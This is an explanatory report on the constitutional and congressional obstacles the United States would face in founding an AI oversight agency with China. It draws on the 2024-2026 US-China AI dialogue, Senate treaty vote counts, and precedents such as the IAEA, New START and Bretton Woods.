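# Legal and political obstacles in the United States to founding an AI agency with China

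## What founding an AI agency with China would require of the United States

An international AI agency would be a permanent body that governments set up to deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a similar body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agency that lacked either country would miss much of what it ought to oversee.

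A President who wanted to found an AI agency with China would have to negotiate at home as well as with Beijing. Presidents can sign almost any agreement at a summit, but its effect afterwards depends on the Constitution, statutes and Congress, and much depends on what the agency would do.

### What an agency is in law

Lawyers use the term "international organization" only for a body that exists legally apart from its members. In 2011 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies rules for states, adopted a two-part test. A treaty or another instrument under international law must establish the organization, and the organization must have its own legal personality, which means that it can itself own property, make contracts, conclude agreements with states and bring claims. Regular meetings between officials from two governments have no legal personality.

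An agency has a founding charter, which sets its purpose and its organs. Its members hold seats and votes. Its money comes from gifts or from dues, which it sets for each member by a formula. The staff work for the agency and not for their home governments. They usually have immunities, so local courts cannot try them for what they do in their jobs, and local police cannot enter the agency's offices or open its files. Agencies differ most in their powers. Many can only study and publish, some can inspect, and a very few can give orders to states.

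A founding member negotiates the charter, including the voting rule, the formula for dues, the site of the headquarters and the terms for admitting other countries. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked out the draft of the IAEA's Statute in Washington in 1956, before a much larger conference adopted it. The Statute gives the members most advanced in nuclear technology seats on the governing board. A country that applies to join the IAEA today must accept the existing Statute and needs the approval of the current members.

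If the United States and China are the only founders, the agency cannot exist unless both complete their domestic approvals. The IAEA's Statute, by contrast, could take effect once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of five named powers. The International Trade Organization is the worrying American precedent. US diplomats did more than anyone to design it, but Congress never approved its 1948 charter, the Truman administration stopped asking in 1950, and the organization never opened.

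Founding an agency has one advantage for a government whose domestic law complicates membership: it has much more room than a late joiner to fit the charter to that law. It can insist, for example, that dues are owed only after its legislature has approved the money, or that inspectors follow its own rules on search warrants.

### Three test designs

An AI agency could be a small secretariat that publishes reports or a body that can halt the training of a model, and the two would face quite different obstacles in American law. Three hypothetical agencies, each more ambitious than the last, allow each obstacle to be tested separately.

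An **advisory agency** is a joint US-China body that shares information and advice, with voluntary funding and no power over members. The United States would have to promise only to take part, by sending people and sharing whatever information it chose. The agency would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports governments are free to ignore. It could compare methods of testing models, keep a register of accidents and publish a yearly assessment, but none of this would require AI companies to change what they do.

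The **inspecting agency** would require the United States to promise annual dues, shield the agency and its staff from American courts, and open data centers and the premises of private AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to foreign inspectors. Some of those inspectors would presumably be Chinese nationals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already sends international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, including American ones. But a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training, are easier to copy than anything in a chemical plant.

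A **limit-setting agency** would make decisions that bind its members to limits on training or deploying advanced AI, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model. The United States would have to promise to obey limits that had not yet been written, and to make its companies obey them. If the agreement itself fixed the ceiling, Congress could see the number first, but a limit-setting agency would choose it later and could change it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, works partly in this way. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the tighter limits bind even those who voted against them. In an agency of two members, each side could presumably block any decision, so Beijing could not outvote Washington. But once the American delegate had agreed to a limit, the United States would be bound under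 international law without any further step at home. The agency would almost certainly need inspectors, because neither government is likely to trust the other to report its own violations.

### Four forms a promise can take

A President can make a promise to another government in four ways, which differ in who has to act. A **treaty**, in the sense of the US Constitution, is an international agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent; the House of Representatives does not vote on it. A **congressional-executive agreement** is a binding international agreement that both houses of Congress authorize or approve through ordinary legislation. A **sole executive agreement** is a binding international agreement that the President makes alone, using authority that comes directly from the Constitution. A **nonbinding commitment** is a written or spoken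 understanding between governments that creates no duty under international law. The President or a subordinate official can make one alone.

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a "treaty", but US law treats treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements differently. All three would bind the United States equally under international law, though they would not necessarily change domestic law. If an agreement governs what private companies must do, Congress will often have to pass implementing legislation, a statute that gives the international obligation effect inside the country.

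### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Everything the two governments have announced on AI appears, from the published texts, to be nonbinding. Their officials held their first meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and issued no joint text. That November, in Lima, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement appeared in the governments' accounts of the meeting, included no way to verify compliance, and did not require a Senate vote.

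President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety only in May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former officials argued that the talks would serve American interests by helping Washington see China's advances and weak points. By July, the two sides were planning a September session, which would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

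That session was part of the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21, a few days before Xi came to Washington on a state visit, that the two countries' trade teams had discussed AI during their economic consultations. At the end of the visit, each government published its own list of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), is an agreement to establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November 2026, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

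The White House published the American list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced, closely matches the Chinese one, with small differences. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November rather than in November, and it calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of any kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI".

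The two sides were able to be more specific elsewhere in the Chinese list. The trade item, which also covers a new US-China Board of Trade, gives a figure of $30 billion for reciprocal tariff reductions and records the two leaders' instruction to carry them out. The AI item gives no figure and requires the two sides only to talk and keep a channel open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

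Some on the Chinese side wanted more. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, laid out three tasks for the November session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. First, the two governments should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Second, they should settle which incidents each must report, how fast, with what information, and what follows if one of them fails to report. Third, they should bring more countries into the discussion. The second task would go well beyond an exchange of views, because governments normally put a duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, into a binding agreement.

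The same commentary includes a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could try out cooperation first, since the federal government might move slowly. But states have little power to do this, because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. A formal arrangement between California and China could therefore still need Congress's consent.

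China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also looked beyond the dialogue, saying on October 23 that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, in the words of Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more modest in a New York speech on November 10, saying that Washington expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported his remarks, added that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Comparing test methods is work for an advisory agency. Writing global rules could lead toward an agency that sets limits,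 though Wang spoke only of discussing such rules.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), republished from Reuters, both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond the Lima sentence of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

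The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the military understanding that Bessent described. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not refer to military decisions. A longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump called for closer cooperation on agricultural products, energy and super intelligence. Both reports record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. For now, the only evidence of the military understanding is therefore what one American official said in a television interview. Bessent's account may well be accurate, but neither side has published the wording of the promise, so it would be hard to hold either side to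 it.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning would not give a date and referred a reporter to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Neither the Chinese reports from Shenzhen nor the published account of Bessent's interview mentions a session. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Gilad Abiri's column urged the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If a separate round took place, neither government appears to have published a result by early December. The next obvious occasion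 is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

None of this amounts to an agency. The published terms include no charter, budget or staff, and they create nothing with its own legal personality. Congress did not vote on the dialogue or the incident channel, and did not need to, because neither imposes a duty on an American company or requires dues. Bessent said in the New York speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that the dialogue began "at President Trump's direction". The President's direction was enough to start talks, but an advisory agency would also need an office and a staff. An inspecting agency would need money every year and access to private data centers, and a limit-setting agency would need American companies to obey its decisions. The talks of 2026 have not yet had to settle how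 many of these things a President can promise China without Congress.

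## The two-thirds vote in the Senate

The Constitution describes only one of the four forms a promise to China could take, the treaty. The two-thirds requirement comes from the Treaty Clause in Article II, and the framers meant it to be hard to meet. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, some delegates wanted to require three-fourths of the senators present, or two-thirds of the whole Senate. Hardly anyone argued for a lower threshold, except for peace treaties.

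### From negotiation to ratification

The President's diplomats negotiate the text of a treaty. George Washington tried asking senators for advice before talks began, but he found it unhelpful and stopped. Later Presidents have consulted senators early only when it suited them. When the two sides agree, the President or an official signs the treaty. The signature shows that the government intends to go ahead, but it does not yet bind the United States to the terms.

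The President then sends the text to the Senate, usually with an explanatory report from the Secretary of State. No law sets a deadline for this, and some treaties are never submitted. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but did not send it to the Senate. The Senate had already resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that exempted developing countries such as China from cutting emissions.

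The Senate refers every treaty to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty, unlike a bill, does not die when a two-year Congress ends. It stays with the committee until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the President. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the committee must report it again in the next one. President Harry Truman submitted the convention against genocide in 1949, and the Senate approved it in 1986. A labor convention he submitted the same year is still pending.

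Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader decides whether and when to call it up. Senators can amend the text, but China would then have to accept the amended version. Usually they instead attach conditions to the "resolution of ratification", the document in which the Senate gives its consent. A reservation changes what the United States is agreeing to do, and an understanding records how the United States interprets an unclear passage. A declaration usually states a policy, such as whether American courts may apply the treaty directly.

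These conditions need only a simple majority, while the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. Opponents who could not defeat a treaty outright might therefore find 51 votes for a condition that the other government cannot accept. Senators can also prolong the debate with a filibuster. Ending one takes 60 votes, but a treaty with enough support to pass already has those votes, so a filibuster mainly delays it.

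The President ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. After a successful vote, the papers go back to the executive branch. According to the U.S. Senate's account of the procedure, the President still decides whether to go ahead. William Howard Taft dropped arbitration treaties with Britain and France in 1912 because he disliked the Senate's changes. If the President ratifies, the two governments exchange formal documents, and the treaty takes effect on the date it specifies.

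### How many Republicans a treaty would need

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, it needs 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. If ten stay away, 60 votes are enough. A senator who dislikes a treaty but does not want to be blamed for killing it can therefore help it pass by not voting.

Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans in the November 2026 elections, the last of them in Alaska, and their caucus will hold 56 seats in the Congress that begins in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). That total includes two senators who are not members of the party but vote with it to organize the chamber (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Republicans will hold the other 44 seats.

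If all 56 members of the Democratic caucus supported a treaty with China, it would need 11 Republican votes. In the outgoing Senate, which has 47 Democrats and 53 Republicans, it would have needed 20. But the Democrats might well be divided, and each one who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one.

| Democratic caucus votes in favor | Republican votes needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
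|---|---|---|
| 56 | 11 | 25% |
| 50 | 17 | 39% |
| 45 | 22 | 50% |
| 40 | 27 | 61% |
| 23 | 44 | 100% |

The bottom row means that President Trump would need at least 23 Democrats to get a treaty through, even if every Republican backed him. Republicans could defeat a treaty without any help from Democrats, even if ten of their own members voted for it.

Grisales (2026) reported in *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government* that power in Washington will be split for the rest of Trump's term. Democrats will run the Foreign Relations Committee and control the Senate's schedule, so a treaty that Trump signed in Beijing could sit in committee without anyone having to vote against it. Democratic leaders might be slow to give him a diplomatic success, or ask for something in return. But Republicans would find it harder to attack a deal with China that their own President had made.

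### Seven treaties

The two-thirds threshold has decided several important treaty votes. The table gives the final vote on six treaties and the number of yes votes each needed, counting only senators who voted yes or no.

| Year | Treaty | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Treaty of Versailles | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| 1957 | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 67 | 19 | 58 |
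| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 74 | 26 | 67 |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 48 | 51 | 66 |
| 2010 | New START | 71 | 26 | 65 |
| 2012 | Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 61 | 38 | 66 |

The Treaty of Versailles ended the First World War with Germany and founded the League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to design. By March 1920 a majority of senators were willing to accept the treaty with reservations drafted by the Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge. Under the most contentious one, the United States had no duty to defend other League members unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson thought this reservation would ruin the League and urged Democrats to vote no. Twenty-three of them did, along with 12 Republicans who opposed the treaty in any form. If seven of those Democrats had voted yes, the United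 States could have joined the League on Lodge's terms.

A Senate controlled by the President's opponents approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bill Clinton submitted it in 1993, but Jesse Helms, the Republican who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, opposed it and held it up. The administration spent months bargaining with him and the Republican leadership, and accepted 28 conditions. The Senate struck out five more that the administration regarded as fatal, including one that would have made American ratification wait for Russia's. Of the 55 Republicans, 29 voted in favor. The American chemical industry's main trade association also supported the convention, even though the treaty opened private plants to international inspectors.

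Two years later the same President lost the Senate vote on the nuclear test ban treaty by a wide margin. Helms had held no hearings on it. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leader gave them one with less than two weeks' notice. By the time supporters realized they were far short of two-thirds, they could not get the vote called off, even though 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a delay. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. China, like the United States, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

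Barack Obama took about seven months to get the Senate to approve New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. He promised some $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, mainly to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican whose view of the treaty carried the most weight with colleagues. Kyl still voted no, but 13 other Republicans voted yes.

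The disability convention would have required much less of the United States. Its supporters said it would not change American law, because it was modeled largely on the Americans with Disabilities Act. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader who had been disabled in the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. Opponents warned that a United Nations committee might interfere with parents who teach their children at home, although the committee could only make recommendations. The convention fell five votes short. An advisory agency with China could meet the same kind of objection, even if it had no power over its members.

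The Law of the Sea Convention never reached the Senate floor. It sets rules for the oceans and created an authority to license deep-seabed mining, and China has been a party since 1996. Clinton submitted it to the Senate in 1994, after negotiators rewrote the mining provisions to meet American complaints. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, and the Navy and much of American business supported it. During another attempt in the summer of 2012, the number of senators publicly opposed reached 34, and the committee's chairman, John Kerry, put off the vote.

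### The atomic agency in 1957

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest precedent for an AI agency with China, because the United States proposed it and founded it with its main rival, the Soviet Union. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* traces the idea to President Dwight Eisenhower's speech at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States held bilateral talks with the Soviet Union before taking a draft to a larger group. The agency's Statute opened for signature in October 1956, and 80 countries signed it, including the United States.

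In *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute*, Eisenhower (1957) asked the Senate on March 22 for early consent. He stressed how little the United States would give up. It would provide nuclear material for the agency's projects only as an inspection system came into operation, and it would not have to disclose secrets. The rules for choosing the governing board protected American interests. He also said there was "reasonable assurance" that countries excluded from the United Nations could not join. He did not name any, but the most important was the People's Republic of China.

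The Soviet Union ratified the Statute on April 8. In Washington the Statute was meeting opposition, much of it from Eisenhower's own party, and on May 2 he met his advisers to discuss the objections. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957), his staff secretary's note of the meeting, lists six objections and the administration's reply to each.

- Critics called the agency a giveaway. The advisers simply denied it.
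- The agency would help more countries to develop nuclear weapons. They would do so anyway, the advisers answered, and the treaty at least provided a way to begin inspections.
- "Red China" could join. The United States could always leave, and Eisenhower added that China would have to submit to inspection in order to get in.
- The United States already had bilateral nuclear agreements and did not need an agency. But those agreements covered only some friendly countries, and many others had no inspections at all.
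- American nuclear material might reach Moscow's satellites in Eastern Europe. Washington could direct its contributions to countries with which it had bilateral treaties.
- Other members might later amend the Statute to America's disadvantage. An amendment needed a two-thirds vote, the United States could leave if one passed, and no amendment would bind it without its own ratification.

Senators would raise most of these objections again, nearly unchanged, in a debate on an AI agency. They would ask whether the agency gave away American technology and whether it would help weaker countries catch up.

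Some of the replies claimed too much. Under the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), safeguards applied to projects that received the agency's help, and applied to other nuclear activities only if the governments concerned asked for them, so joining did not in itself expose a country to inspection. When India ratified the statute, it complained that this arrangement left the great powers "above" a system that smaller states had to accept. The reply about amendments was also wrong. Once two-thirds of the members have accepted an amendment, it takes effect for all of them, and a member that objects can only leave.

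The day after the meeting, Eisenhower saw two Republican senators, William Knowland and Bourke Hickenlooper, for 40 minutes. Knowland led the party in the Senate and was one of the strongest American supporters of the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. No record of the conversation has turned up.

The Foreign Relations Committee then approved American membership over the State Department's protests, but with one condition, according to Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory*. The condition required the President to submit any amendment of the Statute to the Senate. If the Senate formally refused its consent to an amendment that the agency had adopted, the United States would "not remain a member". The full Senate consented on June 18, 1957, by 67 votes to 19, less than three months after Eisenhower had submitted the Statute. He signed the ratification on July 29 (Eisenhower 1957, *Remarks at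 Ceremony Following Ratification of the Statute*), and the Statute took effect the same day.

Congress repeated the condition in a statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of authority and participation in Agency*, the legal authority for American participation ends if the Senate refuses an amendment and notifies the President. This has never happened. In 1962, the Senate approved a larger governing board by 80 votes to 0. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records that roll call together with a change to the weather organization's charter. The People's Republic of China joined the agency in 1984, as the critics of 1957 had feared. In 1988, the Senate approved another amendment by 97 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 732*. The amendment added a board seat for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which made it easier to fit China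 in.

The 1957 vote shows that the Senate will let the United States found an agency with a hostile power during intense rivalry. But the United States promised little. Member countries were asked to share whatever information they thought helpful, and they could decide how much nuclear material to offer. The inspectors dealt mainly with countries that received help, which the United States did not need. An inspecting AI agency would send inspectors into American companies from the start, so the vote is better evidence that the Senate would approve an advisory agency than an inspecting one.

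The condition on amendments would be a serious problem for an agency that sets limits. If senators insisted on approving each new limit as they approve amendments to the Atomic Energy Agency's Statute, every change to a ceiling on computing power would need 67 votes, and the agency could hardly keep up with the technology. The charter could treat limits as ordinary decisions, which a condition copied from 1957 would not cover, but senators would probably notice this and write a stricter condition.

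### Fewer treaties

Presidents now use the treaty process much less than they once did. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States concluded 375 treaties and 2,744 other binding agreements, so treaties made up 12 percent of the total. The Senate approved about 160 treaties during George W. Bush's eight years in office and only about 20 during Obama's. Trump submitted just a handful in his first term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), Presidents now conclude executive agreements and nonbinding instruments more often than treaties.

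The two-thirds rule cannot be the only cause, because the same rule applied under Bush, when the Senate approved dozens of treaties. Most were routine agreements on subjects such as extradition and taxes, which passed without a recorded vote because no senator objected. As the parties moved apart, a single senator could hold up even these. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a group of tax treaties for years because he objected to what they would reveal about Americans' bank accounts. Leaders of both parties also became reluctant to spend days of floor time on a treaty instead of confirming judges.

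The Senate still sometimes approves contested treaties. In September 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which binds countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Twenty-one Republicans voted yes. American manufacturers wanted the amendment, and Congress had already passed a law in 2020 requiring most of the cuts. China was a party, and senators of both parties were annoyed that the Protocol classed it as a developing country, which gave it more time to comply. The Senate therefore voted 96 to 0 to add a condition that the United States must try to have that status removed.

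### Whether a treaty with China could pass

The main argument that an AI treaty with China is impossible is that only 34 senators are needed to block it, and distrust of China is strong in both parties. Those senators could vote no for opposite reasons, some because they think the agency too weak and others because they think it a surrender of sovereignty. The Senate has also turned down a disability convention modeled on an American law, so it would be unlikely to approve an agency that let Chinese nationals inspect OpenAI. No President has ever negotiated a bilateral arms control treaty with Beijing, so the Senate has never voted on one.

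Senators distrusted the Soviet Union at least as much as they distrust China, but they approved several arms treaties with it. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere passed by 80 votes to 19 in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty limiting missile defenses passed 88 to 2 in 1972, and the one abolishing intermediate-range missiles passed 93 to 5 in 1988. The first START treaty, which the Senate approved after the Soviet collapse, passed 93 to 6. The Senate has also approved treaties with the People's Republic of China on more routine subjects, such as a consular convention in 1981 and a tax treaty in 1986.

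This record shows that a two-thirds vote is not impossible. It is a weaker guide to the odds now, because the treaties with Moscow had several advantages that an AI treaty with China would only partly share.

The sponsors of past arms control treaties were often Republicans with a reputation for toughness. Richard Nixon signed the missile defense treaty and Ronald Reagan the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Democrats were already inclined to support both. Trump could play a similar role, which is probably the best reason to think a treaty signed in the next two years would have a chance. He would have to lobby for it himself, and he has so far shown little interest in new rules for AI, even at home.

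Senators could also be reasonably sure that the United States would catch the Soviet Union if it cheated on a major scale. Missile silos and submarines show up in satellite photographs, and later treaties added inspections on the ground. Satellites can find a large data center too, but they cannot show what its chips are computing, and a company can spread a training run over several sites. Until the two governments have a verification method that American intelligence agencies will vouch for, supporters of an agency that sets limits on AI could not offer doubtful senators the reassurance they had about the Soviet Union.

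An AI treaty would restrict private companies, which have money, lobbyists and employees in many states, whereas the arms treaties restricted weapons that governments owned. Such a treaty could still pass, because industry support can win Republican votes, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kigali Amendment. The founders of OpenAI have proposed an agency with inspectors. But companies would find it harder to admit inspectors who answer partly to Beijing than to support inspections in principle.

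The hardest condition to recreate may be a group of minority-party senators willing to vote with the other party. A treaty that united the Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of the Republicans in the new Senate. In the five contested votes since 1997 described here, all on treaties that Democratic Presidents wanted, the share of Republicans who voted yes was 53 percent for chemical weapons, 7 percent for the test ban, 31 percent for New START, 17 percent for the disability convention and 42 percent for Kigali. The share was above a quarter in three of the five, but most of the Republicans who voted yes in those three have left the Senate. Of the 13 who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will sit in the Senate in January.

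Even a promising treaty can fail because of events that have little to do with its contents. Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1979, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 9 votes to 6 that November. In December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly stop an AI treaty with China between its signing and the final vote.

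## Approval by an ordinary act of Congress

If an AI agency could be approved through a congressional-executive agreement, a President would need a majority in each house of Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took this route, and it took effect after the Senate voted 61 to 38 for it in 1993. The disability convention needed two-thirds of the Senate and failed in 2012 with the same 61 to 38 vote in favor.

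Congress can approve an agreement before or after negotiations. To approve in advance, it passes a statute that lets the President make agreements of a certain kind and bring them into force without another vote. Congress did this as early as 1792, when it allowed the Postmaster General to arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices, according to Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*. To approve afterwards, both houses vote on a finished text that the President submits, as they did with NAFTA.

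Advance approval is much more common. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, estimated in *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009) that it accounts for roughly 80 percent of all American international commitments. She thinks Congress has given away too much power this way. The early statutes were narrow, but many later ones are vague, and Congress seldom checks how the President uses them. Congress also struggles to take the power back, because the President can veto a repeal.

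Members of Congress who distrust China would therefore have good reason to insist on seeing an AI agency's charter before they approve it. That need not weaken the President's bargaining position. Hathaway, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that negotiators who need Congress to approve a text can refuse a concession by saying that Congress would reject it.

### Counting the votes

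Congress usually approves an agreement by passing a bill or a joint resolution, which becomes law the same way a bill does. Passage takes 218 votes in the House if all 435 members vote, and 51 out of 100 in the Senate, though the threat of a filibuster usually raises the Senate number to 60.

| Route | House votes | Senate votes | Republican senators needed in 2027 if all 56 in the Democratic caucus vote yes |
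|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | none | 67 | 11 |
| Ordinary statute | 218 | 60 | 4 |
| Statute under fast-track rules | 218 | 51 | 0 |

If every Republican senator backed President Trump, he would need 16 Democrats for a statute and 23 for a treaty.

Absences narrow the gap between the two routes because they lower the number of votes a treaty needs, but not the 60 needed to end debate on a bill. With ten senators away, both routes would need 60 votes. A senator who misses the vote to end debate therefore helps the bill's opponents.

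Unlike a treaty, an ordinary act must pass the House, whose members face election every two years. But if the agency needed money, a treaty would only delay a House vote, because both houses must approve spending. An agency that carries out inspections would need annual dues, so a President would lose little by asking the House at the start.

Congress has at times removed the 60-vote step for trade agreements. Under the fast-track procedure, which dates from 1974 and is now known as trade promotion authority, Congress sets goals for the negotiators and requires them to consult it. If they comply, both houses vote on the resulting bill by a deadline, and members cannot amend or filibuster it. The other government then knows that Congress cannot rewrite the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) counts 16 comprehensive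 free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020. Congress approved 15 under fast track and the one with Jordan as ordinary legislation.

Fast track depends on rules that each house can change. In April 2008 the House voted to suspend the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. The last fast-track law, which covered only trade, expired in July 2021, and Congress had not replaced it by September 2025. Fast track for an AI agreement would require a new law, which opponents could filibuster.

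### Organizations the United States joined by statute

In 1934 Congress passed a joint resolution authorizing President Franklin Roosevelt to accept membership in the International Labour Organization, which drafts standards for working conditions. A majority of each house thus allowed the United States to join an organization created by the Treaty of Versailles, which the Senate had rejected in 1920. To reassure opponents of the League of Nations, the resolution stated that membership brought no obligation under the League's covenant.

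The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are closer to what an AI agency would involve, because the United States led in designing them. Negotiators from 44 countries agreed on the founding texts at Bretton Woods in 1944. In the summer of 1945 the House approved American membership by 345 votes to 18 and the Senate by 61 to 16. The Senate's margin was well above the two-thirds required for a treaty, so the agreements would probably have passed as treaties too. In the same month as that vote, the Senate approved the United Nations Charter, which President Truman had submitted as a treaty.

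Joining the IMF committed the United States to hold its currency at a fixed rate, consult the Fund before changing that rate, and pay a subscription of $2.75 billion. Under the act of 1945, the President may not agree to a change in the American share, or to an amendment of the Fund's charter, unless Congress authorizes it by law. Congress could keep the same control over an AI agency. If the agency sets limits, Congress could go further and require a new statute for each one, which would at least be easier to win than a two-thirds vote.

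Congress was more cautious about the World Health Organization in 1948. Its joint resolution capped the American contribution at $1.92 million a year and declared that membership did not commit Congress to pass any particular law. It also reserved the United States' right to leave on a year's notice, although the organization's constitution has no provision for withdrawal.

These cases show that the United States can help found an international organization, pay for it and accept duties in it without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They are weaker evidence about founding one with a rival. The Soviet Union took part at Bretton Woods but did not join the International Monetary Fund. It did join the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency's statute went to the Senate as a treaty.

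### Whether a statute can replace a treaty

Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether the President may choose freely between a treaty and a statute. *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, is the best-known defense of free choice, which is called interchangeability.

Ackerman and Golove base part of their case on the Constitution's wording. The Treaty Clause gives the President power to make treaties with the Senate's consent, but it contains no wording that makes this the only way to reach a binding agreement. Another clause refers to an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power as something different from a treaty. Congress also has powers over foreign commerce and money, and it may pass laws necessary to carry out the federal government's powers. Ackerman and Golove conclude that the text can plausibly allow agreements that the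 President and both houses make together.

Laurence Tribe (1995), in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*, replied that the missing word "only" proves little. If every procedure in the Constitution were optional unless the text ruled out alternatives, Congress could negotiate with foreign governments without the President, which nobody believes. The framers would also have had little reason to require a two-thirds Senate vote if a President who lacked the votes could bypass that requirement.

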